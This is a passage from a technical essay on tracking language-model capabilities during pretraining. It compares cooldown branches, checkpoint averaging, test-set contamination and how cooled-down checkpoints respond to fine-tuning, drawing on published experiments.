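Published experiments usually fill only part of the table. The MiniCPM comparison and the microanneals with a web-only control vary the data while the rate falls in both copies. The Olmo 3 math gains are measured from a checkpoint before the cooldown to one after it on new data, so both the rate and the data change. Marin came close to testing new data at a constant rate in its "dessert" runs. After its first long cooldown, it held the rate at the low level it had reached and added synthetic math data. GSM8K rose from 50.9 to 61.1 and MATH from 18.4 to 21.1. The new data probably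 explains most of the gain, but the rate was a tenth of its peak, so the result doesn't show what the same data would do at full rate.

Marin's *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation* acknowledges that its earlier cooldown tests had not carefully controlled for changing the data partway through a run. It sets up cooldowns on four mixes, to be compared on loss and MMLU: the original pretraining mix, a newer web collection with code, that second mix plus selected data from OLMo 2, and the third mix plus Marin's own datasets. Including the original mix provides the same-mix branch that many before-and-after comparisons lack, though the design still leaves out the constant-rate copies.

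How much it matters whether the skill was hidden or newly taught depends on the decision. If the worry is that someone could steal a checkpoint and quickly make it dangerous, a high score after a short cooldown is a warning in either case. A cooldown of ten billion tokens is less than 0.2% of the length of Olmo 3 7B's first training stage, which used 5.9 trillion. For a hazardous skill, the most effective data might itself be hazardous, which makes the mix harder to choose. A developer who instead wants to know whether the main run is gaining the skill needs the same-mix branch.

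### Skill or test format

Comparing the four copies can show that the selected data raised a score, but not whether the data taught the model a skill or a format. Marin found that better text alone could lower test scores. In its short cooldowns, replacing 30% of the pretraining mix with sources such as research papers and Wikipedia lowered the loss on similar text but did not improve scores on tasks. Marin attributes this to the sources having less text that helps a model learn from examples in its prompt, such as multiple-choice questions, than the broader web has.

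The best mix was 70% pretraining data, 15% selected text and 15% FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. Replacing all the selected text with FLAN gave lower scores than using only pretraining data. Neither the format practice from FLAN nor the selected text improved scores without the other.

Another Marin experiment, *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, comes closer to holding the content constant. It compared science text in its original form with the same kind of text rewritten as questions and answers, each mixed with ordinary web data. Models cooled down on the two mixes containing rewritten text scored about two points higher on MMLU's science subjects than a control cooled down on web data alone. About 15 billion tokens of specialised data in the rewritten mix did roughly as well as 40 billion in the original form. The rewriting may also have cut irrelevant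 passages, so better content could explain some of the benefit.

The format of the training data can also reduce a score to zero. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data to a microanneal, with and without the special markers that chat systems put around each message. With the markers, the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0 because the model had learned to put them in its answers, which the scoring software then couldn't read. When the team wrote the same chat template in ordinary text, the model scored 46.02. A developer who saw only the zero might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do arithmetic.

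Two tests can help show whether a difference in scores reflects skill or familiarity with the format. The developer can give the same-mix branch several solved examples in its prompt. If its score rises close to that of the branch trained on instructions, the model probably had the skill already and was only unfamiliar with the format. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because a better prompt might still have worked. The developer can also reword the questions and ask for answers in an unfamiliar layout. If most of the gain from selected data disappears, that gain probably came from familiarity with the test.

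### Leaked test questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is a particular danger in a cooldown because the selected data often comes from collections built around the same subjects as the benchmarks, and sometimes from the benchmarks themselves. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their cleaning on the late stages of training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end. Their software sampled short word sequences from each document, looked for matches in the benchmarks and checked the text around each match. Some sources contained complete test or validation sets.

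They then compared a 100-billion-token cooldown on the cleaned data with one on the uncleaned versions. Leaked material had substantially inflated scores on several tests, including two of reading comprehension. But the cleaning also removed benchmark training questions, which are legitimate practice material, so their loss may explain part of the difference. On a hard set of coding problems, the score was close to zero with or without contamination. The model trained on the clean data did better on GSM8K, even though that benchmark had leaked completely.

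Marin had already seen something similar in its 32-billion-parameter model. It ran two cooldowns of about 1.07 trillion tokens from the same checkpoint, with the same learning-rate schedule. The data for the first accidentally included GSM8K test questions, as Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) also reports. The model scored 54.7 on GSM8K after that cooldown and 69.1 after the second, which used cleaner data.

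The test's examples contained calculation tags that were missing from the leaked solutions, and Marin found that the contaminated model gave these tags a very low probability. Its score looked much more reasonable when the prompts used the leaked format. The comparison isn't perfect, because Marin also changed how it shuffled the data, replaced the math sources and later added code. Still, a low score on a leaked test doesn't show that the leak was harmless or that the skill is absent.

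*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that the same number of leaked copies of the MATH test set reduced loss more in larger models. A leak that barely affects a small model could therefore matter in a frontier model.

Developers can measure this sensitivity by deliberately adding test questions to the training data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) started from clean checkpoints of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained them on 25 billion tokens. They inserted five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of programming exercises, into the first 2 billion tokens. They compared the contaminated models with clean ones, both right after this training and after post-training. A developer could similarly add half of a test's questions to the training data of a spare cooldown branch and compare its scores on the two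 halves.

Benchmark questions can contaminate the training data even when the cooldown uses the same data mix as the main run. Marin warns that questions from many common benchmarks appear in widely used pretraining collections, so the cooldown may make the model better at recalling answers it saw earlier. Questions that the developer writes after collecting the training data, and never publishes, are a safer basis for a capability limit.

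## What branches cost, and averaging checkpoints as a cheaper substitute

A cooldown branch uses as much compute per token as the main run, and developers usually discard it after testing. Averaging recent checkpoints of the main run requires no further training, and in several experiments the averaged model scored about as well as a cooled-down one.

### The cost of a series of branches

Suppose each branch trains for a fraction $f$ of the tokens the main run has processed so far, and each one starts at $r$ times the token count of the one before. If the last branch starts at $T$ tokens, the earlier ones started at $T/r$, $T/r^2$ and so on. Together, the earlier branches cost

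$$fT\left(\frac1r+\frac1{r^2}+\frac1{r^3}+\dots\right)\le\frac{f}{r-1}\,T.$$

The sum leaves out the last branch because the finished model needs a cooldown anyway. With $f=0.1$ and $r=2$, the earlier branches together use at most 10% of the run's token count. In a run that reaches 16 trillion tokens, branches at 1, 2, 4 and 8 trillion use 1.5 trillion tokens in total. With $r=1.25$, the limit is 40%.

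Testing more often shortens the time a new skill can go unnoticed, but the cost rises quickly. If the main run grows by a factor of $r$ between branches, the branches cost at most $f/(r-1)$ of the run, where $f$ is the cooldown fraction. Halving the growth between tests, $r-1$, therefore doubles this maximum. With 10% cooldowns, testing each time the run doubles costs up to 10% of the run, and testing each time it grows by 10% costs up to 100%.

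Testing at every doubling also puts the longest gap at the end, when the model is most capable. In the example, 8 trillion tokens pass between the last two branch points. Equal intervals avoid this long final gap but take more compute. With ten equally spaced branches and $f=0.1$, the nine before the last would take 45% as much compute as the run itself.

Late in a run, cooldowns of a fixed length use fewer tokens than cooldowns that lengthen with the run, if they are long enough to work there. A cooldown of $c$ tokens every $\Delta$ tokens adds about $c/\Delta$ of the run's training tokens, however long the run gets. LLM-jp-4's developers used this plan. Their first two branches used about 0.42 trillion tokens, or 7% of the first phase, and they kept the third as the main model. If the second cooldown had been 10% of its branch's training, as the first was, the two would have used 0.63 trillion.

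*Nemotron 3 Super* describes a larger run of 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia calculates that four test cooldowns, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, would have used about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pretraining compute. It averaged checkpoints instead. The model's final cooldown used 5 trillion tokens, after 20 trillion of earlier training. According to the formula, branches at every doubling with cooldowns in the same proportion ($f=0.25$) would have used up to 5 trillion tokens.

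Branches can also save compute if the alternative is to train several models from scratch. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues estimated the saving for the models behind the Chinchilla law, assuming that each model size needed results at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate cosine runs process 70 tokens per parameter in total, while one long run with a 10% cooldown before each stopping point processes 29.5. Their estimate for the whole set of models falls in the same proportion, from $5.59\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to $2.36\times10^{23}$. For a developer who would otherwise train only the longest run, the three earlier cooldowns add 18% to the compute.

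### Continuing from the cooled-down model

Developers can avoid a separate branch by continuing the main run from the cooled-down model, so that the cooldown's tokens also count towards the main run. Wen and colleagues call this method WSD-S.

The cooldown still slows the main run. If progress along the river is proportional to the summed learning rate, a square-root cooldown loses two thirds of the progress the run would have made at the full rate, so it sets the run back two thirds as much as discarding a branch would. A linear cooldown loses half. This fits the slightly better results that Wen and colleagues got from WSD-S for the same total compute.

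Continuing the main run from the cooled-down weights has drawbacks for capability tests. The main run has to wait for the cooldown to finish and can't continue on other machines in the meantime. Any special data in the cooldown also becomes part of the main model's training, which would be a bad idea if the data were meant to bring out a hazardous skill. Hägele and colleagues also cite earlier work in which raising the learning rate again hurt performance and caused forgetting, although careful handling reduced the damage.

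### How averaging imitates a cooldown

In checkpoint averaging, developers average several recent checkpoints from the main run, weight by weight, and can test the resulting model while the run continues unchanged. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the averaged model resembles a cooled-down one.

Let $\theta_0$ be the oldest checkpoint in the average and $\theta_k$ the newest. Let $g_i$ be the total change that training subtracts from the weights between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$, so that $\theta_j=\theta_0-(g_1+\dots+g_j)$. If checkpoint $j$ gets a share $c_j$ of the average, and the shares add up to 1, the averaged model is

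$$\hat\theta=\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\,\theta_j=\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=c_i+c_{i+1}+\dots+c_k.$$

Every checkpoint after $\theta_0$ includes the first change, $g_1$, but only the newest includes the last one, $g_k$. The average therefore gives later changes less and less weight, much as a falling learning rate would.

With four checkpoints and equal shares, the three changes between them count for 75%, 50% and 25%, which imitates a linear cooldown. To imitate another shape, developers choose the $w_i$ they want and work backwards:

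$$c_k=w_k,\qquad c_j=w_j-w_{j+1}\ \ (0<j<k),\qquad c_0=1-w_1.$$

In a square-root cooldown, for example, the three changes should count for about 50%, 29% and 13%. From the oldest checkpoint to the newest, the shares are then 50%, 21%, 16% and 13%.

Averaging checkpoints only approximates a real cooldown, even though the formula is exact. In a real cooldown, each smaller step changes the weights and therefore every later gradient, whereas averaging reuses the weight changes that the main run made at the full learning rate. Tian and colleagues also treat these changes as independent and ignore the optimizer state.

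In the noisy quadratic, averaging the weights of ten independent checkpoints reduces the excess loss from 0.026 to 0.0026, about as much as cutting the learning rate to a tenth. Averaging the checkpoints' losses instead would still give 0.026.

Averaging also leaves the model about as far behind the main run along the river as a cooldown does. An equal average of checkpoints from the last 100 billion tokens lies near the middle of that stretch, about 50 billion tokens behind the main run. A linear cooldown over the same 100 billion tokens moves half as far as the main run does, so it ends up in about the same place.

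An average can't remove an error that all its checkpoints share. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, prove this for a valley with one wall steeper than the other. At a constant learning rate, the weights move further up the gentler wall, so their average lies to that side of the lowest point. A lower learning rate reduces both this bias and the noise. The bias can be very small, though. By their formulas, in a moderately lopsided valley ($a=0.5$ in their example) with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\sigma^2=1$, it adds at most about 0.0003 to the loss, compared with roughly 0.026 from noise. If the river bends, a long averaging window could cause a larger error of the same kind, because the average of points around a bend lies off the river.

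Averaging uses storage instead of training compute. Nemotron 3 Super has 120.6 billion parameters, or about 240 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens, so averaging over a window of 500 billion tokens requires storing 20 checkpoints, or about 4.8 terabytes. Averaging doesn't need the optimizer state, but a branch does.

### Averaged models against real cooldowns

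Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, tested checkpoint averaging at ByteDance on models with up to 200 billion parameters, calling the method Pre-trained Model Average (PMA). During the constant-rate phase, averaging raised the HumanEval score of a 13-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from 31.1 to 36.6, and that of a 100-billion-parameter one from 54.3 to 61.6. These gains amount to about 9 and 12 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

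One experiment compared averaging with a real cooldown by forking the 13-billion-parameter model at 1.4 trillion tokens and training both copies for another 250 billion. One copy kept a constant learning rate, while the other's rate gradually fell. At first, averages of the constant-rate copy's checkpoints scored well above the other copy, but that comparison was unfair because the other copy's learning rate was still high. Once that rate had fallen, the averages and the other copy scored about the same.

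Tian and colleagues ran a similar comparison at Ant Group on a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of them active per token. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, they started a cooldown of 100 billion tokens and also averaged four checkpoints from the main run's preceding 100 billion tokens. The averaged models' scores stayed close to those of the cooled-down models throughout. This is the most useful of the experiments for tracking capability during a run because it repeats the comparison over a long stretch of training. The five cooldowns used 500 billion tokens in total, equal to 5% of the main run's first 10 trillion, while averaging took almost no compute.

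Averaging did better than a cooldown when Tian and colleagues switched to new training data. They took a checkpoint at 10.2 trillion tokens and trained two copies on 400 billion tokens of new, high-quality text, one with a falling learning rate and one with a constant rate. The best cooled-down checkpoint averaged 62.67 across their benchmarks, while the best equal-weight average of the constant-rate copy's checkpoints scored 63.95. Weighting the checkpoints to imitate a square-root cooldown raised that to 64.06. Because they compared the best result from each method and tried several averaging windows, selection may account for part of the equal-weight average's 1.3-point lead.

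Nvidia averaged checkpoints throughout the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Super. At each checkpoint, it tried windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens and kept the best. During the constant-rate phase, the best average scored 2 to 4 points above the raw checkpoint across 12 benchmarks. Choosing the best of three windows makes this gain look slightly larger than it would with one window fixed in advance. The gap shrank during the final cooldown, and by the end the two scored about the same.

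*Nemotron 3 Super* also compares averaging with real cooldowns on a smaller mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Averages that imitated a cooldown of about 500 billion tokens beat the real cooldown, but those that imitated 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion tokens did not. Two of the four test runs in Nvidia's savings estimate are 1.5 trillion tokens long, so about 3 of the 4 trillion tokens saved depend on averaging being good enough at a length where it had no advantage. Averaging may still have been about equal to a real cooldown at that length, in which case it would still save those tokens.

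In the 210-million-parameter model of Hägele and colleagues, averaging checkpoints gave a much lower loss than the raw constant-rate model, but a clearly higher loss than a cooldown. Averaging worked best over windows of up to 2,500 steps, or 256 million tokens. Hägele and colleagues saw the same small gap between averaging and a cooldown across models with 33 to 360 million parameters.

*Anytime Pretraining* got a better result at a similar scale by widening the averaging window as training went on. It trained 150-million-parameter models for up to 32 times the length that the Chinchilla law recommends, and 300-million-parameter models for up to 16 times. At nearly every length tested, a single constant-rate run with averaging came close to matching a separate model trained for that length with its own tuned cosine schedule.

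They first chose the single run's settings with hindsight, picking ones that tracked the cosine results well. They then chose the settings using only the results at 4 times the Chinchilla length and checked them at the other lengths. The single run still stayed close to the cosine results at every length tested except the shortest. A developer partway through a run could choose settings this way, since it doesn't require knowing how the run ends.

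*Anytime Pretraining* analyzes when a constant learning rate is enough, using linear regression on many features of decreasing importance. The variance of the $k$-th feature falls as $k^{-a}$, and its contribution to the correct answer falls as $k^{-b}$. If $b\le a$, much of what the model has to learn lies in minor features, and a constant rate with averaging is the best choice. If $b$ is larger, the rate should fall slowly throughout training, in proportion to $t^{-(1-a/b)}$, even with averaging. For $a=1.5$ and $b=2$, the rate would halve when the number of steps grows 16-fold. The proof covers values of $b$ up to $2a$. Nobody knows $a$ and $b$ for a frontier language model, so we can't tell from the theory whether averaging alone is enough there.

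Hu, Chen and colleagues tested cooldowns and averaging, separately and together, on a diffusion model with 675 million parameters, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They started branches at five points in a run with a constant learning rate and lowered the rate over 40,000 steps in each branch. For averaging, they used an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, in which older weights gradually count for less. The table gives FID, which measures how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

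| Steps at the end of the branch | Constant rate | Cooldown only | Averaging only | Cooldown and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 13.73 | 9.71 | 9.50 | 9.36 |
| 340,000 | 13.82 | 9.52 | 9.42 | 9.23 |
| 360,000 | 11.58 | 9.61 | 9.27 | 9.32 |
| 380,000 | 11.08 | 9.57 | 9.23 | 9.18 |
| 400,000 | 11.15 | 9.49 | 9.21 | 9.12 |

Both methods removed most of the difference between a raw checkpoint and the best result. Averaging beat the cooldown at all five points, and the combination beat averaging alone at four of them, but Tian and colleagues found no benefit from the combination in their language model. The remaining differences in the image study are small, often around 0.1, and all the branches come from one training run, so the disagreement may not mean much.

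Schedule-free optimizers build the averaging into training, so the developer can evaluate an averaged model at any step without saving multiple checkpoints. In the image study, one such optimizer did better than averaging alone at all five points, reaching an FID of 9.05 at 400,000 steps. In the 210-million-parameter language model of Hägele and colleagues, the cooldown matched or beat a schedule-free optimizer. The optimizer's results also depended heavily on its momentum settings. A developer has to choose a schedule-free optimizer at the start, so it can't replace a branch in a run already under way with AdamW.

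### Why the results disagree

| Study | Model | Compared with | Result for averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | 210 million parameters | Cooldown | Higher loss |
| *Anytime Pretraining* | 150 and 300 million | Tuned cosine runs | About the same loss |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 13 billion | 250-billion-token cooldown | About the same scores |
| Tian and colleagues, main run | 16.3 billion | 100-billion-token cooldowns | About the same scores |
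| Tian and colleagues, new data | 16.3 billion | 400-billion-token cooldown | 1.3 points higher |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 30 billion | Cooldown of about 500 billion tokens | Higher scores |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 30 billion | Cooldowns of 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens | No improvement |
| Hu, Chen and colleagues | 675 million, images | 40,000-step cooldowns | Better images |

The length of the averaging window explains some of this. A short window leaves noise in the average, and a long one includes older, less-trained checkpoints. In the ByteDance experiments, averages of checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the unaveraged model early in training, at 204 billion tokens. Later the weights changed more slowly, and wide windows no longer lowered scores. By the end of training, averaging 15 checkpoints scored almost a point higher than averaging 3. These results support using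 a window that grows with the run, which probably helped *Anytime Pretraining* close the gap that Hägele and colleagues had found with fixed windows.

A cooldown over a trillion tokens may also let the model settle in narrow parts of the loss landscape where the main run couldn't stay. Averaging couldn't copy this, because it only combines checkpoints from the main run. This would explain why Nvidia's averages lost their advantage at 1 trillion tokens, but none of these experiments tests the explanation directly.

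Averaging seems to do better than a cooldown when training switches to better text. As the learning rate falls during a cooldown, the model learns less and less from that text. At a constant rate it keeps learning at full speed, and averaging over a short window at the end discounts only the last part of the text. This fits the main-run comparison by Tian and colleagues, where the data did not improve and averaging had smaller gains over real cooldowns.

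How averaging compares with a cooldown also depends on the measure. In Tian and colleagues' experiment with new data, the averaged model scored better on the benchmarks than the cooled-down one but had a higher language-modelling loss (0.697 against 0.675). Similarly, in the image study, averaging at 400,000 steps gave better images than the cooldown but a slightly higher loss on fixed test data (0.4374 against 0.4370). Hägele and colleagues measured the remaining gap using loss, so it might have been smaller or absent in benchmark scores.

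Larger models seem to need longer averaging windows. Li, Ma and colleagues found that the best spacing between checkpoints was about 4 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, 8 billion for 13 billion parameters and 80 billion for 100 billion parameters. They link this to the larger batches used to train large models. With ten checkpoints, the windows would cover roughly 40, 80 and 800 billion tokens. A developer who used a small model's window for a large model would leave much of the noise in. But model size, window length and data all differ between the studies, so the effect of size alone is uncertain.

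A frontier developer can test on its own model whether averaging checkpoints gives about the same scores as a cooldown. It cools down one branch and averages the main run's checkpoints up to the token count where the branch ends. If the two score about the same on the tasks of interest, the developer can use averages instead of branches at nearby points in training. If the branch scores higher, the averages understate what the model would score if training were finished now, and the developer needs real cooldowns when an average's score comes near a limit.

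### Steadier scores

Averaging also makes it easier to see whether a skill is improving. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates two sources of noise in scores during pretraining. The weights fluctuate between checkpoints, and a model's answers to the same question vary between attempts. The paper reduces the first by averaging five checkpoints and the second by using pass@16, which gives the model 16 attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

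Kendall's $\tau$ measures how consistently scores rise during training, based on how often the later checkpoint in each pair scores higher. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that scores rise and fall at random and 1 means that they always rise. In a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, the average $\tau$ on four math and coding tests was 0.652 for raw checkpoints with a single attempt per problem, which means the later checkpoint scored higher in about 83% of pairs. Averaging checkpoints raised $\tau$ to 0.733, and adding pass@16 raised it to 0.808, or about 90% of pairs.

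The improvement varied by test. On HumanEval, averaging alone lowered $\tau$ for this model from 0.378 to 0.310, and only the combination with pass@16 raised it, to 0.631. A higher $\tau$ also doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate. When developers average the last five checkpoints at every save, successive averages share four of the five, so their scores move together and could hide a real but temporary decline in a skill.

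The gain depends on how independent the checkpoints are. If the noise in two checkpoints has an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, averaging $N$ of them multiplies the variance of the noise by

$$\frac{1+(N-1)\,\bar\rho}{N}.$$

Averaging five independent checkpoints leaves a fifth of the variance. If the checkpoints have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, three fifths remain. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that checkpoints billions of tokens apart are nearly independent. That is probably true along steep directions, where the weights' position depends little on where they were a few steps earlier, but less so along flat ones. Tian and colleagues found that saving checkpoints more often brought little benefit beyond a point. Within a window of 80 billion tokens, averages of 2, 4, 8 and 16 checkpoints scored 62.77, 63.36, 63.78 and 63.63.

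At the token prices that Wang, Tian and colleagues assume, 16 attempts at a problem cost about 11.5 times as much as one. The multiple is below 16 because the model has to write every answer but can reuse most of its work on the question. Pass@16 measures success within 16 attempts rather than on a single one, so it is better suited to tasks where an attacker could check each result and keep trying, such as finding a working exploit, than to tasks where the first failure ends the attack.

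### New skills and new data

An equal average of ten checkpoints gives the latest training a weight of only 10%, because only the newest checkpoint includes it. If the main run has just learned a skill, the average may barely show it, and developers may have to wait until more of the averaged checkpoints include it. A branch from the newest checkpoint keeps everything the main run has learned, though the cooldown takes time.

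Averaging also can't use data that the main run hasn't seen. It can estimate the model's score after a cooldown on the same data mix, but not after a final stage of mathematics, code or worked solutions. For that, developers have to train a copy on the new data. They can keep the learning rate constant and average the copy's checkpoints, as Tian and colleagues did. This saves no tokens over a cooldown of the same length, but developers don't have to decide in advance when to stop.

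Averaging could still reduce the training needed to separate the effects of the learning rate and the data. The four-way comparison described earlier needs three extra copies, but with averaging, one copy trained on the selected data at a constant rate might be enough. Raw checkpoints from the main run and the copy would provide the two constant-rate scores, and averaged checkpoints from each would approximate the two lower-rate scores. The developer would have to allow for errors in that approximation, since averaging and a real cooldown differed by 1.3 points in Tian and colleagues' experiment with new data.

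## Cooled-down checkpoints after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Almost everyone who uses a language model uses one that has been through post-training, which a cooldown branch has not. In the most direct experiments so far, cooling a checkpoint down made it a slightly worse starting point for post-training, so the branch's higher score is a weaker guide to the finished model than it would be if cooldown had improved the starting point.

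### Fine-tuning without a cooldown

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under seven learning-rate schedules. One schedule held the rate at $3\times10^{-4}$ to the end. The other six lowered it to zero or to a tenth of its peak, along a cosine curve, along a straight line, or in a linear cooldown over the last quarter of the run. Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with example answers.

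They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla recommendation, and repeated the experiments with a mid-training stage on selected text before SFT. The table compares models trained at a constant learning rate throughout with models whose rate fell to zero in a linear cooldown at the end. Both models in each pair trained on the same number of tokens, as do a branch and the main run at the point where the branch ends.

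| Setting | Base score, uncooled | Base score, cooled | After SFT, uncooled | After SFT, cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | 58.0 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | 66.3 | 67.1 | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 60.7 | 62.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| 1B, plus 150 billion of mid-training | 42.1 | 42.2 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| 8B, plus 225 billion of mid-training | 62.4 | 64.5 | 44.7 | 42.2 |
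| 1B, 2 trillion plus 500 billion of mid-training | 43.7 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 32.3 |

The base scores and the scores after SFT average different tests, so only the uncooled and cooled scores within a setting are comparable. (The listed batch size and step counts would also make the 8-billion-parameter runs twice as long as stated.)

The uncooled model had higher loss in all six settings, by 0.05 to 0.11, and a lower base score in five. After SFT it scored higher in all six, by 0.8 to 2.5 points, and it also outscored every model trained with a cosine or linear schedule. A difference of a point or two could easily be chance in any one setting, but chance alone would put it ahead in all six only once in 64 times.

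The averages combine tests that gave different results. In the settings without mid-training, the score after SFT combines MMLU with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, in which another model judges how well it answers instructions. The cooled 8-billion-parameter model stayed ahead on MMLU, with 43.7 against 42.7, and so did the smaller one after 350 billion tokens. The uncooled models made up for this with higher scores on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. The uncooled model led on MMLU only after 2 trillion tokens, by 0.8 points. For a developer worried about hazardous knowledge, the MMLU result probably matters more than the average.

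The largest gap, in the 8-billion-parameter model with mid-training, comes entirely from GSM8K. After SFT, the uncooled model's score on that test rose from 52.8 to 54.7, while the cooled model's fell from 53.9 to 34.5. Without GSM8K, the cooled model's average after SFT is half a point higher than the uncooled model's. The prompt contained eight worked examples before SFT and only one afterwards, which may explain part of the cooled model's fall, although the uncooled model's score did not fall with the same change. A developer who fine-tuned only the cooled copy would have underestimated the model's arithmetic by 20 points.

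Yano and colleagues swept SFT learning rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ separately for each model and kept the rate with the best AlpacaEval score. In four of the six settings, the uncooled model's best rate was three to ten times higher than the cooled model's. In the 8-billion-parameter setting with mid-training, the best rate for both models was $10^{-6}$, far below the $3\times10^{-4}$ selected for the uncooled model without mid-training. The best rate for AlpacaEval may not be the best for arithmetic, so another rate might have narrowed the 20-point gap.

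### Why a cooled model may be easier to damage

The explanation that Yano and colleagues propose is that a cooldown leaves the weights in a sharper part of the loss landscape. They measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian, $\operatorname{Tr}(H)$, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Near a minimum, if fine-tuning moved each weight by an independent random amount with variance $s^2$, the loss on the original data would rise on average by

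$$\tfrac12\,s^2\,\operatorname{Tr}(H).$$

The models with a falling rate were two to three times as sharp as the constant-rate ones, so the same random change to the weights would do two to three times as much damage. But fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, and the direct evidence that sharpness hurts fine-tuning is weak. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, sharper ones did worse after SFT (correlation −0.71), but with only seven schedules, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

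Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that longer pretraining could make this worse, to the point where a better base model became a worse fine-tuned one, and they called this catastrophic overtraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute it to the falling learning rate at least as much as to the number of tokens.

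Researchers added random noise to the weights of published checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. In two models trained with WSD, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), sensitivity to the noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the cooldown began. The researchers then fine-tuned a series of SmolLM3 checkpoints for the same number of steps. At high fine-tuning rates, checkpoints from after the start of the cooldown lost sharply more general ability than earlier ones, and their internal representations changed sharply more.

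This fits the stability limit described earlier, since a lower learning rate lets the weights stay where the curvature is higher. But the evidence from timing is correlational, and developers often change the data when the cooldown starts, which could contribute. Rofin and colleagues didn't measure how well their fine-tuned models followed new instructions, so a model that forgot more may have learned more in exchange.

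Their experiments also suggest that developers can limit the damage by fine-tuning a cooled branch at a lower learning rate. When they fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of rates and compared them at the same SFT training loss, lower rates preserved more general ability. Yano and colleagues likewise found that lower rates suited the cooled models in most of their settings.

Part of the uncooled models' advantage may simply come from fine-tuning that acted as a cooldown. The SFT learning rate in those experiments followed a cosine curve down to zero, and for three of the uncooled models it started at $3\times10^{-4}$, the pretraining peak. Those models were therefore cooled down on instruction data. If SFT removes the noise anyway, an earlier cooldown gains little and slows progress. In the river picture, a linear cooldown over the last quarter of a run shortens the total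 distance travelled by an eighth. This cooldown effect can't explain the GSM8K gap at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is too low to remove much noise.

Based on their work on MiniCPM, Hu and colleagues instead recommend adding instruction data during the cooldown and also fine-tuning afterward. However, they compared two cooled-down models and did not include one without a cooldown.

### Marin's trouble with SFT

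Marin's eight-billion-parameter model did well on MMLU after the first cooldown but followed instructions very badly after SFT with a recipe that had worked for Llama 3 and OLMo. Greatly raising the SFT learning rate solved much of the problem, and the team also corrected errors in the chat templates. The team suspected that long training at a high learning rate had made the weights unusually large.

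Marin's *Experiment 950* compared three 1.4-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on Tulu data. The model labelled WSD, whose schedule the set-up describes as linear, averaged 0.57 on AlpacaEval over four runs. A model with a cosine schedule and the same peak rate averaged 0.88, and another with a cosine schedule and a lower peak averaged 1.10. All three scores are close to the bottom of the scale, so the differences in practical ability are tiny. For comparison, Marin's finished eight-billion-parameter assistant scored 18.3. Models with larger weights did score lower, and the WSD model had the largest weights.

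Marin explains that many layers rescale their inputs, so large weights barely affect the pretraining loss. But a step of a given size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion, so an SFT recipe designed for smaller weights may not change the model's behaviour enough. The experiment didn't compare cooled and uncooled models, since every schedule lowered the learning rate at the end, but it is relevant to that comparison because a constant rate applies large updates to the weights for longer. Using a single SFT recipe could then mislead in either direction, because the uncooled model might barely learn to follow instructions at a low rate, while the cooled model might forget too much at a high one.

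In another Marin run, an eight-billion-parameter model did better after SFT when Marin extended its first cooldown, lowering the learning rate from $1.7\times10^{-4}$ to $1.7\times10^{-5}$ over about 100 billion tokens. Marin gives no scores, and without a copy trained on the same tokens at the old rate, the improvement could have come from the extra training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every cooldown harms fine-tuning.

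### Flat raw scores and rising tuned ones

Developers can also fine-tune raw checkpoints during a run to see whether training is still making progress. *No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, describes this for 801-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The team gave each of 23 checkpoints a small, fixed course of SFT on 6.33 billion tokens, nearly all of it mathematics, science and code.

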